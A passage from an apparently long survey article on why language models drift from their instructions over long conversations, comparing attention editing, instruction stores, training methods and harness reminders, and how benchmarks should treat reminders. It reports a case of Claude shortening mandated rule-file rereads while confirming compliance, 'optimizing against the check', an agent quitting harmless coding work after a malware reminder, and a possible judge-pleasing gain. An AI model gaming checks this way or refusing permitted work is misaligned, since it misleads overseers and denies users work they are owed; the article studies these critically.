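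Xiang tried the bonus on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with a system prompt to answer only in French. The share of 2,048-token outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. For the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that share rose from 84% to 94–100%, but the share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half also rose, from 19% to 56–69%.

The test exaggerated this side effect, because it forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended, and much of its discussion of the instruction was filler. In eight-turn conversations with natural endings, the model's late replies mentioned the instruction no more than usual. The benefit was also smaller. At best, 29 of 32 conversations stayed entirely in French, compared with 25 without the bonus, a difference that could be due to chance. A constant bonus of the same average size did about as well as one that grew with the context.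 Extra attention to an instruction may therefore help whether or not dilution caused the lapse.

Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, works on the prompt's total share of attention. If that share is *π* in some head, split-softmax replaces it with

*π*^*k*, where *k* lies between 0 and 1

and scales down the weights of all other tokens so that the total is still 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10% and a share of 50% becomes 71%, so the prompt gains most, relatively, where its share has fallen furthest.

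They compared split-softmax with reinjecting the system prompt on the same model, LLaMA2-chat-70B, in 16-turn conversations. Both methods can harm the model's other abilities, so they varied the strength of each and measured the loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For a given loss, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions on average, and it took up no space in the context. But at the one level of loss where they compared the methods turn by turn, split-softmax did better early in the conversation and reinjection did better late, when decay is worst. The experiment used only five system prompts, in 20 pairings.

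Li and colleagues also tried classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. It worked very well in the first round, but much of the benefit didn't carry over to later rounds.

Robinette and colleagues' instruction-guided attention separates the instruction from the rest of the context completely. Each head computes one result from the instruction's tokens alone, *a*_instr, and another from everything else, *a*_c, and then mixes them:

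*a* = 0.6 × *a*_instr + 0.4 × *a*_c

The instruction thus keeps a 60% share however long the conversation becomes, so the design prevents dilution. Robinette and colleagues tested this design alongside the text-based remedies from the previous section. The table shows the proportion of final replies that followed the rule after 50 turns.

| Model and type of rule | No remedy | Rule repeated after a lapse | Instruction-guided attention |
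|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 27B, style | 1.5% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemma2 27B, security and alignment | 58% | 67% | 76% |
| Gemma 7B, style | 47% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemma 7B, security and alignment | 67% | 62% | 65% |

For Gemma2 27B, average compliance over all three conversation lengths rose from 46% to 83%, which is the 79% relative improvement in the paper's headline. Repeating the rule raised it to 78%, so the advantage over a reminder is about five points. At 50 turns, that advantage came entirely from the security and alignment rules, most of which ban certain words or letters. The same change reduced Gemma 7B's average from 57% to 41%, mainly because the model often avoided answering. A fixed 60% share evidently leaves some models with too little attention for the question.

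*Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) tries to avoid this by raising attention to the instruction only when it falls too low. It reports better instruction following on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, with no loss in text quality. But *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the method could make a model focus on the instruction instead of answering the user's question, much as Xiang's larger model did.

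Such methods can also be slow. According to *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), editing the full table of attention weights is incompatible with FlashAttention, a widely used way to compute attention quickly. The paper's own method therefore makes its changes before the attention step.

Other researchers steer the model towards a behaviour by changing its internal state rather than its attention, for example by adding a fixed vector. The effect of this steering can also weaken as the context grows. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a quotation format. With one existing method, compliance had fallen by more than half at 16,000 tokens. It fell less with a method designed to preserve the model's normal attention.

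### Keeping instructions in a separate store

A harness can also reduce dilution by shortening everything else. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, describe a system called REA that keeps standing instructions apart from the rest of the conversation. When a user sends a message, REA does the following:

1. A recogniser, made up of simple rules and a small language model, checks whether the message contains an instruction meant to last. If so, REA saves the message in the instruction store.
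2. REA compares the message with earlier exchanges. It keeps closely related ones in full, keeps moderately related ones with the model's reply compressed into a few vectors, and leaves out the rest.
3. It builds a new context from the stored instructions, the selected exchanges and the new message.

REA supplies the instructions with every input, as a harness with frequent reminders would, but it also relies on training the model to write and read the compressed replies. Hong and colleagues trained two small sets of extra weights for this on 40,000 conversations. In the dilution formula, REA leaves *P* unchanged and reduces *t*.

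| Version tested on Mistral 7B | Adherence score |
|---|---|
| Full history | 5.76 |
| Compressed replies | 7.37 |
| Compressed replies, history selected by topic, no instruction store | 1.95 |
| Full REA | 8.18 |

A system that selects history by topic tends to remove a rule such as "start every reply with O" from the context, because the rule has little in common with a question about sport. The score of 1.95 therefore doesn't measure decay, and the fair comparison is between 5.76 and 8.18.

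Some of that gain seems to come from removing the model's own earlier replies. With the instruction store in place, REA scored 6.63 when it kept all those replies and 7.89 when it discarded them. This again fits Robinette and colleagues' finding that models copy their own past lapses.

REA also gives a first estimate of how often software misses rules when it has to find them in a user's messages. In a test of 418 messages, the recogniser missed 11% of the lasting instructions. Only 62% of the messages it flagged contained such an instruction, but false alarms matter less than misses. Adding one irrelevant message to the store lowered the adherence score to about 7.7, while dropping all the true instructions lowered it to about 2.0. The test messages came from an instruction-following benchmark, and a recogniser would probably miss more of the offhand remarks that real users make.

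### Training a model to act as if reminded

Meta used an early training-based fix, Ghost Attention, when it developed its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Take a conversation and attach an instruction, such as one to speak French, to every user message.
2. Let the current model write the replies. Because the instruction is always recent, the model mostly obeys it.
3. Delete the instruction from every user message except the first.
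4. Train the model to produce the last reply from this edited conversation.

The model thus learns to write the replies it previously wrote with repeated instructions, even after those repeats are deleted.

Ghost Attention did not eliminate instruction decay. In Li and colleagues' experiment, instructions faded within eight rounds in LLaMA2-chat-70B, which belongs to the model family Meta trained with the method. Part of the reason may be that Meta used a narrow range of training instructions, mostly about languages, hobbies and public figures to imitate.

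Context distillation, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021, removes the instruction from the context altogether. A copy of the model with fixed weights acts as a teacher and sees the instruction *c* and the request *x*. The student sees only *x*. Training adjusts the student's weights *θ* to minimise the average over many requests of

KL( *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) ‖ *p*_*θ*(*y* | *x*) )

where *y* is the reply and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. When it reaches zero, the student behaves without the instruction exactly as the teacher does with it.

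An instruction that isn't in the context can't be diluted, but the trained behaviour may still weaken in long conversations, as ChatGPT's safeguards did. Ordinary context distillation also handles only instructions chosen before training, so it would suit a permanent rule but not a user's request to leave the payments folder alone. Ghost Attention aims to teach a more general skill. The model still reads an instruction at the start and learns to keep following it.

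The same objective can describe that skill. Let *h* be a long conversation that includes the original instruction, and let *r* be a reminder placed at the end. A developer can train the student to minimise

KL( *p*(*y* | *h*, *r*) ‖ *p*_*θ*(*y* | *h*) )

over many instructions and conversations. The teacher gets the reminder and the student doesn't. Ghost Attention approximates this by training on replies sampled from the reminded model.

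*DIAL* extends distillation to instructions that weren't in the training data. Its developers leave the language model's weights unchanged and train a small adapter, an add-on with 20.6 million parameters for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The adapter reads the instruction and adjusts the model's internal state at each token. Its teacher combines the model's predictions with and without the instruction in the prompt:

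*p*_teacher ∝ *p*_without^(1 − *α*) × *p*_with^*α*

Here *α* is a strength setting, unrelated to Xiang's rate of forgetting. At *α* = 1 the teacher is the ordinary prompted model, and higher values exaggerate the instruction's effect. The adapter attends only to the instruction and the 16 internal states it edited most recently, so the instruction's share of the adapter's attention doesn't shrink as the conversation grows.

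Converting an instruction from text into such an adapter can lose much of its detail. With the adapter set to *α* = 2 and no instruction in the prompt, Gemma 2 followed 73% of rules about the whole reply, such as writing in capitals, compared with 81% with the instruction in the prompt instead. The figures were 49% and 79% for rules about particular words or passages, and 10.5% and 89.5% when a certain word had to appear in an exact position.

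The adapter worked better as a supplement to the instruction in the prompt, raising overall accuracy from 80.2% to 83.7% at a strength of *α* = 0.5. Too much strength did harm, and at *α* = 2 accuracy on exact positions fell to 50%. For types of rule absent from training, adding the adapter at *α* = 1 changed accuracy by at most 4.4 points across six models and lowered it in two. All these figures come from single prompts, so they measure how faithfully the adapter conveys an instruction but not how long the effect lasts.

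Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, trained models to follow system prompts in general. They collected 1,850 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and from HuggingChat, a free chat service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the rules in each prompt and wrote user messages that either fitted or conflicted with them. They used this material to train models on example replies and on pairs of better and worse replies.

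Mu and colleagues tested on 14 prompts kept out of the training data. In 504 of the test cases, the context contained 5 to 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, meant to draw the model away from its system prompt. These cases resemble instruction decay, although the distracting text is artificial. They report that realistic training data and classifier-free guidance both improved performance considerably, but conclude that current techniques still fall short.

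They also found a weakness that has little to do with length, so training a model to remember its rules for longer would not fix it. They gave models a system prompt for an adventure game with 1 to 20 extra rules, each requiring the model to output certain text under a certain condition. The models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rate approached zero as the number of rules grew, even with short contexts and no conflicting instructions.

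### Training on whole conversations

Li and colleagues blame instruction decay on a mismatch between training and use. Developers train models on continuing text and on feedback about single replies, but people use them for open-ended conversations. If that is right, developers should train models on late turns of a conversation as well as early ones.

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for models that play a person in a conversation. The model generates its side of a full dialogue, and another language model scores each of its messages from 0 to 1 for consistency with the assigned persona or with what the character said before. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring messages more likely. The input for each message is the whole conversation so far, so the model is also trained to stay in character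 when the persona's description is far back.

The paper reports that this reduced inconsistency by over 55%. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 35–38% by which reinjection slowed the student persona's decline in Leins and colleagues' experiment, because the two numbers measure different things on different models. The trained model also learned from the paper's own consistency scores, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce what the judge scores highly.

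*AdvancedIF* (2025) introduces a benchmark and a method for training models with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of requirements that a reply should meet. This training raised a model's score by 6.7 points on a test that includes system prompts and conversations of several turns. But an average over a whole test can rise because the model follows instructions better from the start. To show that training has reduced decay, a developer would have to compare scores on early and late turns, both before and after training. For example, a model that improves from 80% to 90% at turn 1 and from 50% to 60% at turn 50 has gained ten points at each, but it still loses 30 points over the conversation.

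The most relevant evidence for recent models comes from OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that training for long runs had led to progress, but gave no figures. The decay in Canaverde and colleagues' 50-turn dialogues shows that training has not yet removed the problem in general. However, the amount of decay varied widely between models, which suggests that much of it is avoidable.

### Training compared with reminders

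The advantage of training is clearest for instructions that no developer foresaw. A model that had learned to keep following instructions in general would not need a prewritten reminder or software like REA's recogniser, and would do so in any harness. But DIAL's adapter had small and mixed effects on unfamiliar rules, so developers can't assume that training will generalise this broadly and would have to test the model on types of instruction absent from training.

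Reminders are still much faster to change than the model, since training needs suitable conversations, computing time and a check that nothing else got worse. For a small model, computing time may not be the main expense. Training DIAL's general adapter for Gemma 2 took 99.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that costs about $300, as much as 5,000 sessions with the discarded 300-token reminders priced earlier. Training a leading model would cost far more, but the developer pays for training once per model and for reminders in every session.

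Some providers let companies that rent their models train them in limited ways, but those companies usually can't edit attention or add an adapter of their own design. Attention editing leaves the weights unchanged, but the developer must still control the software that runs the model.

The side effects also differ. Too much attention to an instruction can make a model discuss it, avoid the question or lose accuracy on other work. Training could make a model hold on to an instruction too firmly and, for example, keep answering in French after the user has asked for English. To undo this habit, the developer would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. Users replace and cancel their own rules in real conversations, so the training data should include cases where the right response is to stop following an earlier instruction.

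Few of these studies compare training with reminders on the same model and task. Li et al. and Robinette et al. compared reminders with changes to attention, which involve no training. The DIAL paper comes closer. In ten-turn conversations, it compares naming a concept once, restating it every turn and using the trained adapter. But expressing a concept is a looser task than obeying a rule, and ten turns is short. A stronger test would run the same long conversations on a model before and after training, with and without reminders, using instructions that were not in the training. It would show whether training makes reminders unnecessary or whether the two together work better than either alone.

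Reminders and training are also less opposed than the dispute suggests, because reminders can help produce the training data. Ghost Attention generates its training examples with repeated instructions, then removes the repetitions and trains the model to act as if they were still there. A company that already uses reminders could do the same with its own sessions. It would collect the replies that followed a reminder, keep those that obeyed the rule, delete the reminders and train on the result.

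This kind of training is also limited by how well the reminder works, because a reminded model that still breaks the rule provides poor examples. Repeating the rule corrected only a small share of the lapses in three of the four models that Robinette and colleagues tested, so imitating the reminded model would leave most of those lapses in place. Training only on the compliant replies would help, provided the model sometimes complies. Reinforcement learning can go further because it rewards following the rule, whether or not a reminder would have produced that behavior, but the developer then needs a reliable way to score every turn.

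## What reminders do to behaviour, and what users can see

A model trained on replies that were generated with a reminder in the prompt also learns the reminder's other effects on them, so these side effects matter whichever remedy a developer prefers. Some affect how well the model does its work. Others concern the user, who gets an answer that depends on text they did not write and usually can't see.

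### Reminders that fire when nothing is wrong

In a Hacker News thread titled *Regression* (2026), a developer complained that every time an agent in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, read a file, the harness added an instruction to check the file for malware. The agent spent time and tokens on the check and found nothing. It then quit because it took the instruction to mean that it must not write or change any code, and the developer paid for each of these sessions.

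The reminder came with every file, and its wording apparently let the model apply a rule about malware to ordinary code. One commenter got around the problem by telling Claude that the code wasn't malware. Another suggested that the harness run the check and, if the file was harmless, restore the context from before the check so that no discussion of malware could influence later steps. That would work for a reminder that only triggers a check, but a reminder about how to write the code has to be in the context while the model writes it.

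A narrower trigger would cause fewer false alarms, but it would also miss more of the cases that the reminder exists for.

### Whose words the model takes them for

A chat model receives its context as a series of messages, each labelled with a sender. According to Anthropic, Claude treats text in a user message as coming from the user, and text in a system message as coming from the operator, the company that runs the product. Suppose a user asks for a detailed essay and the harness adds "keep this reply under 50 words" to the end of the message. Two incompatible requests then appear to come from the user. The model might follow the wrong one, or apologise for overlooking a limit that the user never set.

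For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic tells developers never to put a harness notice and the user's words in the same block of text. In its own chat apps, Anthropic appends the long-conversation reminder to the person's message and relies on an explanation in the system prompt to identify its source. But that explanation is itself an instruction at the start of a long context, so it may become less effective along with the instructions the reminder is supposed to protect. The prompts Anthropic publishes for its apps don't apply to its API, so other developers who append reminders to user messages have to write their own explanation.

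Moving the reminder to a system message doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even in system messages. The company advises developers to state what has changed, such as the remaining token budget, because ordering Claude to ignore the user is less effective.

### A reminder obeyed in form only

A 2026 forum post, *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, describes a reminder that Claude acknowledged every time without fulfilling its purpose. A programmer had set up a hook, a script that the harness runs at certain moments, which occasionally instructed Claude to reread a file of coding rules. Claude had to call the file-reading tool before doing anything else, even if the rules were already in its context, and then print a sentence confirming that it had reread the file.

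In one session, Claude made the call but limited how much of the file the tool returned, reading 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines on seven occasions. The programmer writes that Claude skipped four-fifths of the file, which suggests the file was about 150 lines long if this refers to the first two readings. Claude would then have read 112 of the roughly 1,050 lines in seven full readings, or about 11%.

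The shortcuts started when the hook happened to fire twice in a row. Claude read the whole file the first time, and the programmer guesses that it skipped most of the second reading as redundant. Each shortened reading then stayed in the context as an example for the next, which fits Robinette and colleagues' finding that models copy their own past lapses.

This is one person's anecdote about one session. The post doesn't specify which Claude model was running. It also retells the coding rules as a story about a peanut allergy, so it's unclear which rule Claude broke, or whether a full reading would have prevented it. When the programmer asked for an explanation, Claude replied that it had "optimized against the check", but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it.

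Several commenters blamed the hook's wording. In their experience, Claude models tend to disregard commands given without a reason, especially those that include a ritual such as announcing that the file has been reread. The programmer now explains the hook's purpose, forbids partial readings and has Claude grade its own compliance, but reports no results.

A simpler fix would be for the hook to insert the rules itself, because a model told to fetch its instructions can skip that step. The anecdote also shows why developers shouldn't count acknowledgements as adherence, since Claude scored 100% by that measure.

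Leaving out the reason for a rule may cause trouble even when the model obeys it. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares that prompt with the one for Fable 5. The older prompt discouraged bullet points without saying why, and Breunig thinks this is partly why the model wrote dense paragraphs of short points, like a bulleted list with the bullets taken out. The newer prompt relaxes the rule and explains that formatting can feel too formal in a personal chat. The older prompt also gave target numbers of searches for different kinds of question, which Breunig guesses Claude followed too literally. The newer one only tells Claude to use as many as it needs. These are standing instructions, not reminders, and his explanations are guesses, but a reminder that repeats a badly worded rule would presumably make such effects stronger.

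### Whether repetition wears reminders out

OpenDev's agents started to ignore reminders that came on every turn. If that is habituation, sending more reminders would eventually stop helping. There is little controlled evidence for or against this.

The student persona experiment shows no sign of habituation. At the last rating, conversations with five reminders scored slightly higher than those with three, although habituation should have made the fifth reminder weaker than the third. But five reminders may be too few to show the effect. When Robinette and colleagues put the rule in every user message, Llama3 70B complied somewhat less often after 50 turns than after 10, even when all its earlier replies had followed the rule. That drop could come from habituation or from the longer context.

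An experimenter could separate the two by making two versions of the same 50-turn history, one with the rule in every message and one with the rule only at the start and in the last message. The length and the earlier replies would be almost identical, so if the model obeyed the last message less often in the first version, repetition would be the likely reason. The experimenter should also score the rest of the reply, because models can start talking about an instruction when it gets extra attention, as they did when researchers directly increased the models' attention to it.

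### The dispute over Claude's long-conversation reminder

Anthropic's long_conversation_reminder has drawn more complaints about tone than any other reminder. Its stated purpose is to help Claude keep its instructions. Codependent AI, a website about what its users call relational AI, dates the first dispute to the summer of 2025 and a second wave of complaints to 2026, after Anthropic updated its usage policy. These dates come from one user community's recollection.

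Bernard Fitzgerald quotes some of the reminder's text in his essay for UX Magazine. It told Claude not to open a reply by praising the user's idea, to evaluate theories critically, and to give honest feedback even when the user might not like it. It also told Claude to avoid reinforcing a user's beliefs if Claude noticed signs of mania, psychosis or loss of attachment with reality.

Fitzgerald objects that Claude turned abruptly from a collaborator into a cold critic, and that it began looking for mental illness in people merely because their conversations were long. One user he quotes complained that every long chat ended up about the reminders. Fitzgerald writes of devastating psychological harm, but his essay is a complaint based on his own experience and unnamed users' reports, so it doesn't establish how many people reacted this way.

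Part of the sudden change may have been the reminder working as intended. If the system prompt already told Claude to be candid, and Claude had drifted towards praise and agreement over many turns, a late reminder would have corrected all of that drift at once. A user used to the friendlier tone would experience the correction as a change of personality. Starting the reminders earlier would make each correction smaller. But if the reminder's text went beyond the system prompt, it added new rules in the middle of a conversation, and users had more reason to complain.

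The concern about users' mental state is harder to defend when length alone triggers the reminder, because the reminder then appears in every long conversation. Suppose, using invented rates, that one long conversation in 1,000 involves someone who is losing touch with reality, and that the reminder makes Claude voice unwarranted concern in 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 long conversations, 100 would involve someone with the problem, and Claude would voice unwarranted concern in 999 others. The reminder might still be worth having if it helped enough of the 100, but most of the people who noticed it would be right to feel misjudged.

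Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered these complaints publicly. In its account of how it protects users' well-being, Anthropic says it shapes Claude's behaviour in conversations about suicide and self-harm partly through the system prompt. Its published prompts now cover many of the disputed topics. The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 contains the passage about mania and psychosis almost as Fitzgerald quotes it, but adds that reasonable disagreement with Claude doesn't count as detachment from reality. It also includes an instruction to use a warm tone and avoid condescending assumptions about the user's judgement.

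The prompt Anthropic published for Opus 5 in November kept the line about disagreement and added an instruction to raise concerns about someone's mental health kindly and avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation". These lines address what users complained about, though there is no evidence that the complaints led to them. Anthropic doesn't publish the reminder's text, so outsiders can't check whether it still contains the passages Fitzgerald quoted.

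Most of these objections apply only to particular reminders. Better wording could have prevented the cold tone and the refusals to edit harmless code. A message that the tests haven't run since the last edit gives nobody a reason to feel watched. Even with careful wording, though, any trigger will sometimes fire at the wrong moment, and any added text competes with the user's request for the model's attention. For a short reminder about the task, the harm may be too small to notice.

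### What users can see

Good wording also doesn't help a user who doesn't know the reminder is there. A company can disclose that reminders exist, what triggers them, and what text they contain. Anthropic discloses that its chat apps use reminders, but it gives little detail about what triggers them and doesn't publish their text.

Users sometimes see the text of a reminder. Codependent AI describes the long-conversation reminder as a silent addition that the user never sees in the chat, but Fitzgerald read it in Claude's thinking logs, the record of the model's reasoning that the app displays. They can both be right if the app hides the reminder but Claude repeats it while reasoning.

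Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, praises Anthropic for publishing current and past prompts for its chat apps, but regrets that it doesn't do the same for Claude Code or for Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. He also found that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending an abusive conversation that are not in its published prompt. When he asked about them, the model's reply described further blocks of instructions after the core prompt, covering memory, web search and other features. A model can be wrong about its own context, but this account fits Anthropic's statement that it publishes only the core prompt.

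In coding tools, users see even less. According to *Transparency & Trust*, a blog analysis of Claude Code, the harness adds 4,000 to 6,000 tokens of system prompt before the model reads the user's message, and attaches tagged reminders to the conversation. These reminders may be missing from saved transcripts, as a commenter on the rereading post found after intercepting Claude Code's traffic.

This makes odd behaviour hard to explain. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reported in May that nobody, apparently including Anthropic, fully understood why Claude was giving this advice. A user who gets it can't tell whether it comes from training, the system prompt or a reminder.

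A hidden reminder can mislead users about why the model said something. Someone who suddenly gets a question about their mental health will naturally assume that something they wrote prompted it, but that may be wrong if the conversation's length triggered the reminder. A one-line notice that long conversations trigger a standard reminder would correct this assumption without revealing the wording.

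Fitzgerald argues that safety instructions should stay out of sight, because people who can read them feel watched. But hiding the text wouldn't stop Claude's tone from changing, and would leave users with no explanation for the change. He also asks for clear information about what changes and for consent beforehand, which a company can't offer while keeping the mechanism secret.

The case for withholding the text itself is stronger. A user who knows the exact wording and tags can write a convincing fake reminder, or instructions that cancel the real one. And if the harness sends a reminder every few steps, showing every copy would clutter the conversation.

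Neither reason is a strong argument against disclosing that reminders exist and roughly when they appear. A user who knows that length triggers a reminder can avoid it by starting a new chat, but anyone can do that already. Disclosing what triggers a classifier is riskier, because an attacker who knew the exact conditions could look for wording that avoids detection. A company could name the subject that a classifier covers and keep the details private. To avoid clutter, the app could show a small marker that users can open.

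Developers of coding agents have less reason to hide reminders from users, because most of these reminders concern ordinary work. Seeing the text would help users understand why the agent changed what it was doing.

Many developers will also already have a record of their reminders. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that deleting an old reminder from the conversation invalidates the reasoning the model produced after it. For accounts opened since 31 August 2026, the API by default rejects a request that still includes that reasoning. Anthropic's one-turn reminders avoid this problem because they stay in the developer's copy of the conversation, so a developer who uses them could show users every reminder without extra logging.

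## Should tests measure adherence with reminders removed?

Whether a test should remove reminders depends on what the result is for. A company choosing a coding agent for its staff wants to know how often the agent will follow their rules in daily use, so it should test the agent as deployed, with every reminder switched on. A company planning to build its own agent on the same model wants to know how well the model keeps its instructions without another company's reminders, which it can measure only by removing them.

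Scores that rank products reliably can be poor evidence about the models inside them. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this for nine benchmarks that score whether agents complete tasks. They defined reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models alone from the same data. Hardy and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a ranking state whether it is meant to rank systems or models.

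An invented example shows how the distinction could change a buyer's decision.

| Product | Adherence with reminders | Adherence without | Reminder gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 62% | 34 points |
| B | 93% | 90% | 3 points |

As deployed, A is better. If the reminders are missing from a share *p* of sessions, average adherence, in percent, is 96 − 34*p* for A and 93 − 3*p* for B, so B is better once reminders are missing from more than about 9.7% of sessions. A leads by 94.3% to 92.9% when 5% of sessions lack reminders, and B leads by 92.4% to 89.2% when 20% do.

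A subagent may not get the main agent's reminders, and a reminder can also fail to load within the product. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, OpenDev's harness continues with only the system prompt if it can't find a reminder's template. That is sensible design, but in a product like A, adherence would drop from 96% to 62% and the user would see no error message.

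### Whether the bare condition tests anything real

A developer can object that testing without reminders measures a system nobody uses. If every session of product A includes the reminders, the 62% result will never apply to a customer, and the time spent measuring it could have gone into the product. A sensible decision, such as keeping the system prompt short because the reminders contain the detail, might even lower the score.

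This objection is fair for a company with one product that never changes its model. It is much weaker for a company that sells the model, because its customers put the same model into many harnesses. For customers who call it through the API and add no reminders, a test without reminders matches how they use the model. Even the developer of product A will eventually replace the model, and will then need to know how well the new one follows instructions without reminders to decide whether to keep the old reminders.

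The bare condition has a different limitation, which is that it doesn't isolate the model. Removing the reminders from product A leaves its system prompt, its tools and its way of shortening long sessions. The 62% therefore describes A's model in A's harness, and a claim about the model in general needs results from several harnesses. Hardy and colleagues give a formula for this. With *t* tasks and *h* harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is

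*M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *H*/*h* + *E*/(*t* × *h*))

where *M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models. *T* is the variance that arises because different models suit different tasks, *H* is the same for harnesses, and *E* is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with *t* but leaves *H*/*h* untouched. If *H* is as large as *M*, a test in one harness can never exceed a reliability of 0.5, while a test in four harnesses can approach 0.8. In the real data, unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, they would have raised it only from 0.148 to 0.153.

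### How much the harness alone moves scores

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness makes a large difference to scores. If they are right, buyers can't safely treat a product's score as the model's. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, while six leading models tested in SEAL were only 4.9 points apart. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among models of similar strength.

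Most comparisons of this kind use a single run of each combination, so some of the difference may be chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, checked this by repeating identical runs. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. On a set about ten times as large, eight of twelve differences between two harnesses were within 5 points.

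But some pairings of model and harness did much better or worse than others. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it doesn't continue replies that hit the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. A harness effect measured on one model may therefore be reversed on another.

Broader comparisons also find that the model matters more than the harness on average. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times as wide as that between the best and worst harness, after adjusting for benchmark difficulty. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, found that average harness effects ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points, while models were up to 27.2 points apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 still varied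 by 5.3 points between harnesses. These results don't refute Zhang and colleagues' claim, which covers only models of similar strength, because including a few weak models widens the gap between models without changing the effect of the harness.

Small tests can make the harness look more important than it is. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate on 15 customer service tasks ranged from 40% to 67% depending on the harness. That is a difference of four tasks, and the paper estimates the noise from single trials at about 13 percentage points.

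Safeguards around a model can also lower its score. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable blocks more requests about subjects such as cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and Fable scored 55.8%. The difference is about twice its standard error.

All these figures count completed tasks, so they could miss a large change in adherence. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) comes closer to the question by adding reminders that tell coding agents to check their work. When the harness sent them as system messages, adding them raised average scores on two benchmarks by 3.1 to 3.8 points. When it sent the reminders that followed edits as user messages instead, adding reminders raised the average score by 5.4 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 0.3 on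 the other.

The effect of reminders varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. On a third benchmark, MiniMax-M2.5 gained 12.5 points from reminders, while GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each lost 12.5. Because all three changes equal exactly one-eighth of the scale, the benchmark probably has few tasks, and a handful of results may explain the differences. Even so, a tester shouldn't assume that a reminder gap measured on one model applies to another.

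### What benchmarks and developers report now

Chat benchmarks often come close to testing adherence with reminders removed, because researchers usually give the model a scripted conversation without a product's reminders. Examples include SEQUOR's single-constraint dialogues and Multi-IF, which Kutomanov describes as 4,501 conversations in eight languages. Each Multi-IF conversation has three turns, and the second and third each add a requirement while the earlier ones stay in force. Performance fell with every turn for all 14 models tested, from 87.7% to 70.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview. But three turns is short, and because the requirements increase with each turn, Multi-IF can't separate instruction decay from the difficulty of following more rules.

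Newer benchmarks use longer conversations. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) has Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns and tests, among other skills, whether a model delays an action until its preconditions are met. This resembles Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent to do nothing until she said so. But few benchmarks run the same conversations with and without repeated instructions, as Epstein and colleagues did in 2024.

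Agent benchmarks need a harness, so the test conditions depend on its settings. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench in Claude Code's "--bare" mode. Anthropic's *CLI reference* lists what this mode doesn't load automatically, including hooks, plugins, saved memory and the project's file of standing rules. Skipping hooks removes reminders that users have added, but the list doesn't include the reminders built into Claude Code, so it's unclear whether those were active. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same comparison comes from a public leaderboard that used OpenAI's own harness, so the comparison is between models combined with their harnesses.

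Anthropic reports safety results both for the model on the API with no system prompt and for the model in the Claude.ai app with a nearly final version of the app's system prompt. The table gives the share of harmful single requests that each model handled safely, and the share of simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm in which it behaved appropriately throughout.

| Model | Single requests, no system prompt | Single requests, Claude.ai | Self-harm conversations, no system prompt | Self-harm conversations, Claude.ai |
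|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 96.9% | 99.5% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

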